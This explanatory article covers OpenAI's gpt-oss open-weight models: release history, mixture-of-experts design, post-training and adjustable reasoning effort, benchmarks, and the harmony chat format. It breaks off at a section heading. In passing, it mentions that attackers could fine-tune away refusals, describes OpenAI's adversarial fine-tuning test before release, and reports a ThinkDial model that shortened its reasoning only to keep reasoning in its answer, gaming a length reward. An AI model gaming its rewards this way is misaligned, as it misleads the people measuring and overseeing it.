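# Post-training of OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight reasoning models

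## What is gpt-oss, and what did OpenAI release?

gpt-oss is a pair of large language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI normally keeps its models on its own servers, where customers can send them text but cannot copy them. It published these two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as files that anyone can download, run, alter and pass on, free of charge. In the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company describes them as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, which came out in 2019.

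Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI trained them in much the same way as its closed models, including training to refuse harmful requests. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can supplement that training with filters and account bans, and it can replace a model if problems emerge. It cannot do any of this to a copy of gpt-oss on someone else's computer, and the computer's owner can train the copy further. gpt-oss is therefore a test case for which kinds of training still make sense when a developer cannot take its model back.

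### Some terms

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Anyone with the weights and a program to run them has a working copy of the model.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but isn't reliably helpful, and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant with particular skills, manners and limits. OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss using both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, developers train the model to imitate example responses. In RL, the model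 produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Before answering, a reasoning model writes text for itself, called its chain of thought (CoT). Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read the full CoT. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes mostly from post-training.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. The term is easily confused with "open-source", which describes software released with its source code, so that others can see how it works and rebuild it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to source code would be the training data and training code, which developers seldom publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard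 definition of open source. Mozilla does mention a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published a national model with its weights, data and training code.

gpt-oss is open-weight in this sense. Asked on its help page whether the models are open source, OpenAI answers that it uses the terms "open models" and "open-weight". It has not been strict about this. The "oss" in the name is the usual abbreviation for open-source software, and on its page at Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, OpenAI calls gpt-oss-20b an "open-source language model".

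### The two models

Both models handle text only. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that came with the release, gives their dimensions.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts active per token | 4 | 4 |
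| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory needed | one 80 GB GPU | 16 GB |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the four highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. The larger model therefore needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. It still needs memory for all 117 billion, because the next token may use different experts.

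Memory was thus the obstacle to running the models cheaply, so OpenAI compressed them. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and at that precision gpt-oss-120b would need about 234 GB of memory, or three high-end graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI stored the expert weights, which make up well over 90% of the parameters, in the MXFP4 format, which averages 4.25 bits per parameter. At that size, the 114.7 billion expert parameters take up about 61 GB. If the remaining 2 billion or so stay at 16 bits, they add another 4 GB, and the total of about 65 GB matches the published file size. OpenAI post-trained the models with this compression in place, so people download the same compressed version that was post-trained.

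OpenAI pretrained the models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Their knowledge stops at June 2024. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the smaller model took a little over a tenth of that.

OpenAI said in its announcement that gpt-oss-120b matches or beats o4-mini, one of its smaller closed reasoning models of the time, on competition coding, general problem solving and tool use, but wrote in the model card that it "approaches" o4-mini. The more cautious wording fits better in at least one area, multilingual general knowledge. On a test that professionals had translated into 14 languages, OpenAI measured an average of 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 85.2% for o4-mini. In Yoruba, the scores were 62.4% and 70.8%. Between the two open models, size matters much more for knowledge than for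 mathematics. With reasoning at its highest setting and no outside tools, gpt-oss-20b solved 91.7% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and gpt-oss-120b solved 92.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 71.5% and 80.1%.

### What came with the weights, and what did not

Along with the weights, OpenAI released the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and software for producing text in harmony, the chat format it used to train the models. It also released example tools and reference code for running the models on two common platforms. Before launch, it arranged support from more than a dozen hosting companies and makers of software for running models, so that many people could use gpt-oss on launch day without handling the files themselves.

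OpenAI did not release the base models, the training data or the training code. Outsiders can therefore examine the finished models in any way they like, but they cannot compare them with the base models or repeat the post-training with one ingredient changed. The main source on how OpenAI produced a given behaviour is the company's own short description.

The architecture, by contrast, is public. The model card explains how the router picks its four experts and combines their outputs. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, mistakenly reported for Fortune on launch day that OpenAI had not described the router, a crucial and proprietary part. Goldman also cites Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who argued before the release that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components and avoided proprietary training techniques, to give nothing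 away. Patel seems right about the components, but the claim about training is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it post-trained gpt-oss with a process similar to the one for o4-mini. It seems more accurate that OpenAI used its proprietary methods and published only the result.

OpenAI licenses the models under Apache 2.0, a standard, permissive software licence that allows modification, redistribution and commercial use. According to OpenAI's help page, use of the models is also subject to a separate gpt-oss usage policy. The page has a form for reporting content that violates the company's policies. But OpenAI does not see what people do with copies they run themselves, and it cannot switch those copies off. To enforce the policy against a user who ignores it, OpenAI would have to learn of the violation and then rely on the law.

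### How OpenAI came to release them

In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board proposing to release an open language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the email after it came to light in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Altman wanted to act "before Stability or someone else does" (referring to the start-up Stability AI), and expected the release to discourage rivals from publishing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. OpenAI released no such model at the time.

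Competition from China pushed OpenAI toward releasing an open model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower cost. Altman conceded that month that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Other strong Chinese models followed, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. In March Altman announced that OpenAI would release its own open-weight model.

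The company's stated reasons had more to do with customers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 1 April, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. At the launch, OpenAI told reporters that it was proactively giving users what they wanted. Goldman thought the release was clearly a strategic response to open competitors, and noted that OpenAI had declined to publish any comparison with DeepSeek or Qwen. Both explanations could be true, but companies had wanted control over their data for years without getting an open model from OpenAI. The timing, like the 2022 email, suggests that competition strongly influenced the decision.

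OpenAI first planned to release the model before the end of June. Altman then delayed it until later in the summer because, The Decoder reported, the research team had made unexpected progress that needed more time. In July OpenAI postponed the release again, without setting a new date. The second delay was due to security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Such concerns are understandable, since the release can't be reversed. Before publication, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as a capable attacker might, to see how dangerous the model could become, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for serious concern.

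### Why a "model card"

OpenAI usually releases a document called a system card with a major model. For gpt-oss it wrote a "model card" instead, explaining in the introduction that the models "will be used as part of a wide range of systems" that other people build and maintain.

ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI can surround the model with instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. A system card can describe how the whole system behaves because OpenAI runs all of it. With gpt-oss, OpenAI supplies only the model. A hospital might run it behind strict filters on a private network, a hosting company might offer it with light filters, and a hobbyist might use none. OpenAI says that the models follow its safety policies by default, that some developers will need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own products, and that those who deploy the models will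 make their own decisions about safety.

It also warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or optimise them directly for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. So the only safeguards OpenAI could send out with every copy were those in the weights, which the recipient can change.

### Where the models stand in late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. In August 2026, OpenAI's help page on its open-weight models covered only the original pair and gpt-oss-safeguard, a version for checking content against a written policy. The models OpenAI announced between September and early November, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, were closed. When Amazon (2026) launched its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models, none of them from OpenAI.

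The most substantial of OpenAI's smaller, specialised models is Privacy Filter, which Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) dates to 22 April. It finds personal details in text so that software can mask them, and sorts them into eight categories such as names, account numbers and passwords. OpenAI says the model has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active, and also released it under Apache 2.0. Privacy Filter labels text and does not generate it, so it cannot be misused as an assistant and has no need to refuse requests. OpenAI has also released circuit-sparsity, a research model with 0.4 billion parameters.

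OpenAI's public support for open weights has grown firmer. In July 2026, 25 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. OpenAI joined soon after, and *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (Sina, 2026) puts the resulting number of signatories at 35.

The strongest open-weight models are now well ahead of those available in August 2025. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Amazon reports 77.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, above the 71.3% of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, though closed models keep a wide lead on several harder tests. gpt-oss is still in use. In April 2026, Hugging Face's download counters showed 7.35 million for gpt-oss-20b and 4.34 million for gpt-oss-120b. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, an essay from the same year, places gpt-oss-120b among models that balance performance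 against price. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported the performance of the company's own new chip running gpt-oss-120b.

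## How were the models post-trained, and how does adjustable reasoning effort work?

OpenAI has described the post-training of gpt-oss in a few sentences across three texts. In the launch announcement, it says the process was similar to o4-mini's, with a supervised fine-tuning stage and a "high-compute RL stage". In the model card, it compares the RL techniques to those used for o3, another closed reasoning model of the same generation. Three days after the launch, it posted the card to a research archive with a new abstract that adds a third method, "large-scale distillation". Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model.

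These statements are compatible, but they leave out most of what someone would need to repeat the work.

| Part of post-training | What OpenAI has stated | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | It took place | The examples, their number and their origin |
| RL | High-compute, similar to o3, on problems from coding, maths, science and other fields | The algorithm, graders, rewards and amount of training |
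| Distillation | Large-scale | The teacher model, the method and the stage |
| Tools | Browsing, Python and developers' own functions | The practice tasks and how it scored them |
| Reasoning effort | Three levels, with longer CoTs at higher levels | How it trained the levels |
| Compression | Expert weights in MXFP4 during post-training | How it updated the compressed weights |

### From base model to reasoning model

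In SFT, each training example pairs a prompt with a complete response, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that response. For a reasoning model, the response normally includes a CoT, so the model learns the basic pattern of thinking before answering. SFT teaches a format quickly, but the model learns only from existing solutions.

RL lets the model learn from its own attempts. OpenAI has not explained its version, but other developers have published theirs. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka, describes the method DeepSeek popularized with R1, which relies on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

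Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers, including their CoT, more likely and the tokens of the wrong answers less likely. Over many problems, the model acquires habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. No one has to write examples of these habits or grade the reasoning itself.

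Coding, maths and science suit this kind of grading well. But OpenAI also says it wanted the models to follow its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and a simple program cannot check that. OpenAI must have used other examples or graders for this, including for the safety training in the same process.

OpenAI could have used distillation at several points. In the simplest form, a teacher model writes responses and the student learns to imitate them through SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation from more than 40 teachers. OpenAI has named no teacher for gpt-oss. Its own reasoning models are the obvious candidates, and learning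 from them would help explain why gpt-oss resembles ChatGPT in personality, although OpenAI attributes the resemblance to the RL techniques.

gpt-oss has since become a teacher itself. When Nvidia wanted to give its Nemotron 3 Ultra model a cheaper reasoning mode, Raschka reports, it used responses that gpt-oss-120b had written at medium effort as SFT examples.

### Learning to use tools

OpenAI taught the models to use three kinds of tool during post-training. A browsing tool lets them search the web and open pages to find facts they do not know, including any from after June 2024. A Python tool runs code in a notebook that keeps its variables between calls. The third kind is any function that a developer defines, such as one that looks up a customer's order. The developer describes the function and its inputs, the model writes a call in the required form, and the developer's software runs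 it.

A model can call these tools while reasoning, read the results and then continue reasoning. In one of the launch examples, a user asks gpt-oss-120b to find leaked details about its own design. The model makes one search and then 27 more browsing calls before it correctly answers that it has 128 experts per layer. OpenAI trained the models to work both with and without tools, and the system message specifies which tools are available.

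Tools help more on some tasks than on others. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the AIME 2025 problems without tools and 72.9% with them. At high effort, tools raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 91.7% to 98.7%, slightly above the larger model's 97.9%. Python is a great help in competition mathematics because it can do exact arithmetic and test thousands of cases. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, tools raised gpt-oss-120b's high-effort score only from 80.1% to 80.9%.

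On Tau-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service with developer functions, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.8% and o4-mini 65.6%. However, *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review from the week of the launch, collected many users' reports of the models struggling with tools. It also included reports that many people had configured them incorrectly, so some of the early complaints may reflect faulty set-ups.

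### Post-training in 4.25 bits

OpenAI post-trained the models with the expert weights in MXFP4. This format stores each weight as a 4-bit code, which allows only 16 combinations. Each block of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so the same codes can represent very small numbers in one block and larger ones in another. The scaling factor adds 8/32, or 0.25, bits per weight, bringing the average to 4.25.

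Such coarse rounding changes almost every weight slightly. If a developer rounds the weights only after training, the model has no chance to adapt, and the errors can add up from layer to layer. Rounding during post-training lets SFT and RL improve the rounded model's behaviour and compensate for some of the errors.

One training update is usually much smaller than the gap between two neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding would erase it. Developers commonly avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. They run the model with rounded values, apply the updates to the precise copy, and round again. OpenAI has not said whether it did the same. It also has not published scores for an uncompressed version, so outsiders cannot tell how much the compression reduced quality.

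### What the effort setting does

A developer sets the reasoning effort with a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message, which comes first in the harmony format. The other levels are medium (the default) and high. The line is ordinary prompt text and does not switch models or change the weights. It works because post-training taught the models to associate each level with a shorter or longer chain of thought. Raschka points out that adding the same line to an arbitrary model's prompt would not work.

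*ORBIT* (2026), a paper on controlling reasoning length, distinguishes systems like OpenAI's, which offer a few broad levels of effort, from those that set a fixed token limit. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with such a limit from the South Korean company Naver. Naver added an instruction to think for at most N tokens, with N between 1,024 and 16,384, and used RL to train the model to comply. This makes costs predictable, but the user has to guess how much reasoning a problem needs.

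gpt-oss makes that judgement itself, and the effort setting shifts it up or down. On questions that test for social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 24 tokens of reasoning at low effort and 86 at medium. On AIME problems at high effort, OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss-20b is more than 20,000.

The effort level also seems to have little effect on which problems the model reasons about longest. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the length of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning with the time people took on the same 160 problems, which asked for the best explanation of some facts. The correlation was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high effort, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which tested both gpt-oss models at all three levels, also concludes that the setting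 does not change how closely a model's effort follows human effort.

### How a developer can train such a control

OpenAI has not published the reward or the examples that produced the three effort levels. Raschka describes two usual methods: SFT on examples that pair each effort label with reasoning of a suitable length, and RL with a length penalty that is heavy at low effort and light or absent at high effort. Raschka's informed guess is that OpenAI combined the two for gpt-oss.

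Within weeks of the release, a team led by ByteDance (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce gpt-oss's adjustable reasoning effort in *ThinkDial*, starting from an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They used complete chains of thought as examples of high effort, then cut them to about half their length for medium and a quarter for low. They added a sentence to end the shortened reasoning smoothly, had a model write a new answer, and kept only examples that were still coherent and correct.

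After SFT on these examples, they ran 95 steps of RL that rewarded correct answers at high effort, to maximize the model's performance. For another 40 steps, they also rewarded shorter answers. They scored each answer's length against the other answers to the same problem, from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest, and multiplied that score by 0 at high effort, 0.5 at medium and 1 at low. A correct answer earned 1 at high effort whatever its length, but between 0.5 and 1.5 at low effort. Wrong answers could lose points for being long but got no bonus for being short.

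Both stages mattered. When He and colleagues left out the SFT examples, the effort levels interfered with each other during RL. High-effort accuracy on AIME 2024 was then 84.7% of what the same base model reached with ordinary reasoning training, compared with 108.4% under the full method. The model also learned to shorten its CoT but continue reasoning in the answer, which increased the total length. The team countered this by penalising answers that contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". With the complete method, accuracy and length fell together in much the same way as in gpt-oss-120b, which the team also tested. This makes it plausible that OpenAI used something similar, but different training methods can produce the same pattern.

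DeepSeek has published a more exact formula. For V4.1-Flash, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts a number b between 1 and 100 in the system prompt and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

penalty = min(C, k(b) × ℓ / L), where k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest penalty allowed. The factor k(b) sets how heavily each token is penalized. It equals k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort used in training, and drops by 63% each time b rises by τ. DeepSeek compares answers only with others at the same effort level, so a long answer at high effort is never marked down against a short one at low effort.

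A simplified calculation shows why such a penalty controls length. Suppose the chance of a correct answer grows with the logarithm of the length, as a + c ln ℓ, where ℓ is the length in units of L. Ignoring the cap, the model maximises a + c ln ℓ − kℓ, where k is the penalty per unit of length. The maximum is where the accuracy gained from one more token equals the penalty for it, so c/ℓ = k and ℓ = c/k. Halving the penalty therefore doubles the length. Because the penalty falls exponentially as b rises, equal steps in b multiply the length by a constant factor and add equal amounts of accuracy.

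A uniform length penalty weighs most heavily on hard problems, which need long reasoning. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded their model only if its answer was correct and shorter than a chosen multiple of the average length of correct answers to the same problem. The multiple ranged from 0.5 at the lowest effort to 2.5 at the highest. In one test at the highest setting, the model used about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

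Distillation is another way to give a model adjustable reasoning effort. According to Raschka, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of Kimi K3, one for each combination of three effort levels and three types of task, and then distilled them into a single model. OpenAI's mention of distillation is consistent with a similar method for gpt-oss, but nothing it has published points to one specifically.

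### When more thinking helps

OpenAI published scores for both models at every level. These are percentages, without tools on the first three tests.

| Test | 120b low | 120b medium | 120b high | 20b low | 20b medium | 20b high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 |
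| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| Tau-Bench Airline (customer service) | 42.6 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| HealthBench Consensus (health conversations) | 90.6 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 82.6 |

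Raising the reasoning effort helps most in mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b solved about 15 at low effort, 24 at medium and almost 28 at high. On GPQA Diamond, its score rose 6 points from low to medium effort and another 7 from medium to high. gpt-oss-20b at high effort outperforms gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on AIME and SWE-Bench Verified, but not on GPQA Diamond or MMLU. Extra reasoning can therefore make up for smaller size on some tasks, but less so on those that require more knowledge.

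OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the output length adds roughly the same number of points to the score. If a doubling adds 6 points, the model needs 2,000 more tokens to gain them when it starts from 2,000, but 16,000 more when it starts from 16,000. The gain per doubling must also shrink as a score approaches 100%.

The extra tokens are worth their cost only if a correct answer is valuable enough. Kleinman and colleagues express this tradeoff as the expected reward minus the cost of the tokens. On AIME, moving gpt-oss-120b from medium to high effort raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, so the move is worthwhile if the additional tokens cost less than an eighth of the value of a correct answer.

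Each increase in reasoning effort barely changed gpt-oss-120b's score on HealthBench Consensus and slightly lowered gpt-oss-20b's. This subset of the HealthBench health test uses criteria on which several physicians agreed, and gpt-oss-120b already met about 90% of them at low effort. On the full HealthBench, which is harder, its score rose from 53.0 to 57.6 with more effort. *Medmarks* (2026), an independent collection of medical tests, also found that both models did better at high effort than at medium.

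The smaller model's drop on Tau-Bench Airline, from 42.6% to 38.0%, may be partly noise. The test has only 50 tasks, so the difference is about two tasks, and OpenAI gives no margins of error. But long reasoning could also hurt performance on tasks with many steps, by leading the model to take an unnecessary action or lose track of an earlier instruction.

Independent tests suggest that higher reasoning effort helps mainly on hard problems. In the comparison with human thinking times, gpt-oss-20b solved 82.5% of the 160 problems at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. On the 52 problems that people found hardest, its score rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, a gain of eight correct answers. The total rose by only six, so the model did slightly worse at high effort on the other 108. *BiasTrace* also found that gpt-oss-120b gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low.

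A longer CoT does not necessarily mean a better answer. *Medmarks* found that both models wrote more on the questions they got wrong, and calls this overthinking. The pattern may also arise because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) sought a better measure of effort than length, using the share of tokens on which a model's prediction was still changing in its later layers. In the models it tested, including gpt-oss, a higher share went with higher accuracy on maths and science tests.

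Newer models show similar limits. DeepSeek found that V4.1-Flash reached most of its top accuracy at effort values of 60 to 80, with less than half the tokens it used at the maximum setting. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the kind of data work large companies do, GPT-6 Astra's score rose with each increase in effort, from 33.3 at low to 51.8 at extra-high. But Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 at medium to 24.4 at high. In 65 runs it filled its context window, which happens sooner with longer reasoning.

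### What the models do not know

The models' weakest results are on simple factual questions. SimpleQA contains about four thousand short questions, and PersonQA asks for public facts about people. OpenAI ran both benchmarks without browsing and counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

| Test | Result | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
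| | Wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA | Correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| | Wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

On the remaining 5% of SimpleQA questions, gpt-oss-120b gave neither a correct nor a wrong answer, presumably because it declined to guess. When it did answer, it was wrong about 82% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. It declined to answer about 21% of PersonQA questions, so it can decline to guess, but it does so much too rarely.

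OpenAI's explanation is that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Lack of knowledge accounts for the few correct answers but does not fully explain the many wrong ones, because the model could have answered "I don't know" instead. RL may contribute to the guessing. If a grader gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score. OpenAI has not said whether its graders for gpt-oss worked this way.

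Longer reasoning can help a model recall or combine facts, but it cannot recover a date that the weights do not contain. Browsing can look up the missing date, and OpenAI notes that it tends to reduce hallucinations. For factual work, a search tool is therefore likely to help more than a higher effort setting.

### Is synthetic data to blame?

Some early users thought the gaps in gpt-oss's knowledge came from its training data. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, the software engineer Goedecke compared gpt-oss with Phi, a series of small Microsoft models trained heavily on synthetic data (text written by other models). Phi models did very well on benchmarks but disappointed many users. Goedecke saw the same pattern in gpt-oss, which seemed to know a lot about science but little about popular culture. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the work on Phi, moved to OpenAI in late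 2024, and Goedecke bet that Bubeck had helped train gpt-oss on synthetic or heavily filtered text.

Goedecke also suggested that OpenAI may have trained on generated text because it is easier to control than text from the internet, and a company that cannot recall a model has good reason to control what it learns. Goedecke acknowledged having only public information. VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* reported similar speculation from others.

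The bet was partly right. The launch announcement lists Bubeck as a contributor, and the model card lists him as an author. OpenAI also confirms that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge. Large-scale distillation normally involves synthetic text, so the models very probably learned from a good deal of it.

But Goedecke's claim is mainly about pretraining, where a model acquires most of its knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, for instance, treats performance on knowledge tests as largely determined by pretraining. OpenAI could have pretrained gpt-oss on ordinary web text and then distilled o3's reasoning into it during post-training. OpenAI has not said who or what wrote the pretraining text.

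Model size and the subject matter of the training data could also produce much of this pattern. gpt-oss-120b answered two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as gpt-oss-20b, though OpenAI describes the same data for both. The pretraining emphasis on science and code would leave less room for films and celebrities, even if people had written all of the text. o4-mini, which scored somewhat higher, still gave wrong answers to three quarters of the questions.

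Synthetic data could plausibly have contributed to the models' narrow knowledge, but there is no good evidence that it is the main cause. A direct test would compare models of the same size trained on different mixtures of data, or at least examine the unreleased gpt-oss base models.

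## How does the harmony chat format work, and whose instructions come first?

OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss to use a chat format called harmony. The format separates the models' reasoning from their answers, carries their tool calls, and labels each message with a role that determines its authority.

### Why a chat model needs a format

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and plain text does not reliably show where one participant stops and another begins. The model might answer a question and then invent the user's reply. A chat format prevents this by putting markers around each message to show who wrote it and where it ends. After enough training on conversations in one format, the model produces the markers itself, including the one that signals the end of its answer.

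Each marker is a single special token that stands for nothing else. OpenAI built the gpt-oss tokenizer, which has 201,088 tokens, by adding the tokens that harmony needs to the vocabulary it uses for models such as GPT-4o. If a user types the characters of a marker, well-written software encodes them as ordinary text, so the user cannot forge a system message that way.

Software converts the conversation into the harmony format before the model runs, then parses the model's output and selects what to display. Hosting companies and programs such as Ollama handle this for their users, but anyone who writes their own software has to handle it themselves. OpenAI (2025) warns in the documentation of its harmony library that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without the format.

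### Markers, roles and channels

Each message consists of a header and its content. Seven markers give it structure.

| Marker | Function |
|---|---|
| Start | Opens a message; the header follows, beginning with the author's role |
| Channel | Comes before the name of the channel in the header |
| Constrain | Comes before the data format of a tool call, usually JSON, a common notation for structured data |
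| Message | Ends the header and opens the content |
| End | Closes an ordinary message |
| Call | Closes a tool call and stops the model so that the tool can run |
| Return | Closes the final answer and stops the model |

The return marker appears only when the model generates it. When software later adds that answer to the conversation history, it replaces the return marker with an end marker. OpenAI's guide initially described this incorrectly. A user pointed out in a discussion on the gpt-oss-120b Hugging Face page that the guide didn't match the software, and OpenAI employee Dominik Kundel confirmed that the error was in the guide.

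OpenAI's harmony guide defines five roles. The system message contains basic settings, such as the knowledge cut-off, the reasoning effort and the built-in tools. The developer message contains instructions from whoever built the application, along with definitions of any functions the model can call. User messages come from the person asking, assistant messages come from the model, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls.

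The names "system" and "developer" are confusing because harmony's developer message does the job that a "system prompt" does for most other models. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) explains that the company's software therefore turns any message labelled "system" into a developer message. To change the real system message, a programmer has to set separate options for the model's identity and reasoning effort.

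Each assistant message also has a channel. The final channel is for the answer. The analysis channel is for the CoT, which OpenAI advises developers not to show to users because it does not meet the same safety standards as the answer. The commentary channel is for calls to developers' functions and for the occasional preamble, a short note to the user about what the model is about to do. Calls to the built-in browsing and Python tools usually go on the analysis channel.

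A tool call also needs a recipient, so the model writes "to=" followed by the tool's name in the header. The software then passes the content to that tool.

### A weather question from start to finish

OpenAI's harmony guide includes an example about the weather in Tokyo. The guide uses three slightly different names for the weather function, which is defined as get_current_weather.

The system message comes first. The software writes a start marker, the word "system" and a message marker, followed by the settings. These identify the model as ChatGPT and give its knowledge cut-off as June 2024, the date as 28 June 2025 and the reasoning effort as high. The message also lists the three channels and requires function calls to go on the commentary channel, then closes with an end marker.

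The developer message has the same structure. It instructs the model to "Always respond in riddles" and defines two functions, one for finding the user's location and one for getting the current weather. The weather function requires a location and optionally takes a temperature unit, either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The user message contains only the question "What is the weather in Tokyo?"

The software then adds a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. It generates a channel marker, the word "analysis" and a message marker, then writes that the user wants the weather in Tokyo and that it needs the weather function. After an end marker, it starts a second assistant message on the commentary channel, with functions.get_current_weather as the recipient. A constrain marker introduces the word "json", and the content gives the location as Tokyo. The model then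 generates a call marker and stops.

The developer's program reads the recipient and the location, looks up the weather, and adds the result to the conversation as a tool message. The message's header has the function's name as the role and the assistant as the recipient. Its content gives the temperature as 20 and "sunny" as true. The program then adds another start marker and the word "assistant" so the model can continue.

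The guide's example ends there. In normal use, the model may reason again on the analysis channel. It would then use the final channel to write a riddle about a sunny day at 20 degrees, and end the message with a return marker.

The user sees only the question and the riddle, unless the model writes a preamble. In the discussion on OpenAI's Hugging Face page, one user told gpt-oss-120b to announce its plans before any tool call. The model wrote on the commentary channel that it would call the weather function for Tokyo, then called it. The same user said the model does not usually write preambles.

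Many other open models, particularly Alibaba's Qwen family, use a simpler format called ChatML. *ChatML vs Harmony* explains that ChatML has one marker for the start of a message and one for the end, and that its basic roles are system, user and assistant. The reasoning sits inside the assistant's message between a pair of "think" tags, and tool calls have their own tags. Software has to search the message for these tags to separate the reasoning from the answer, whereas Harmony puts the two in separate messages with labelled headers. Harmony also adds a developer role, so a hosting company and the developer who uses its service can give the model separate instructions.

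### Why old reasoning disappears

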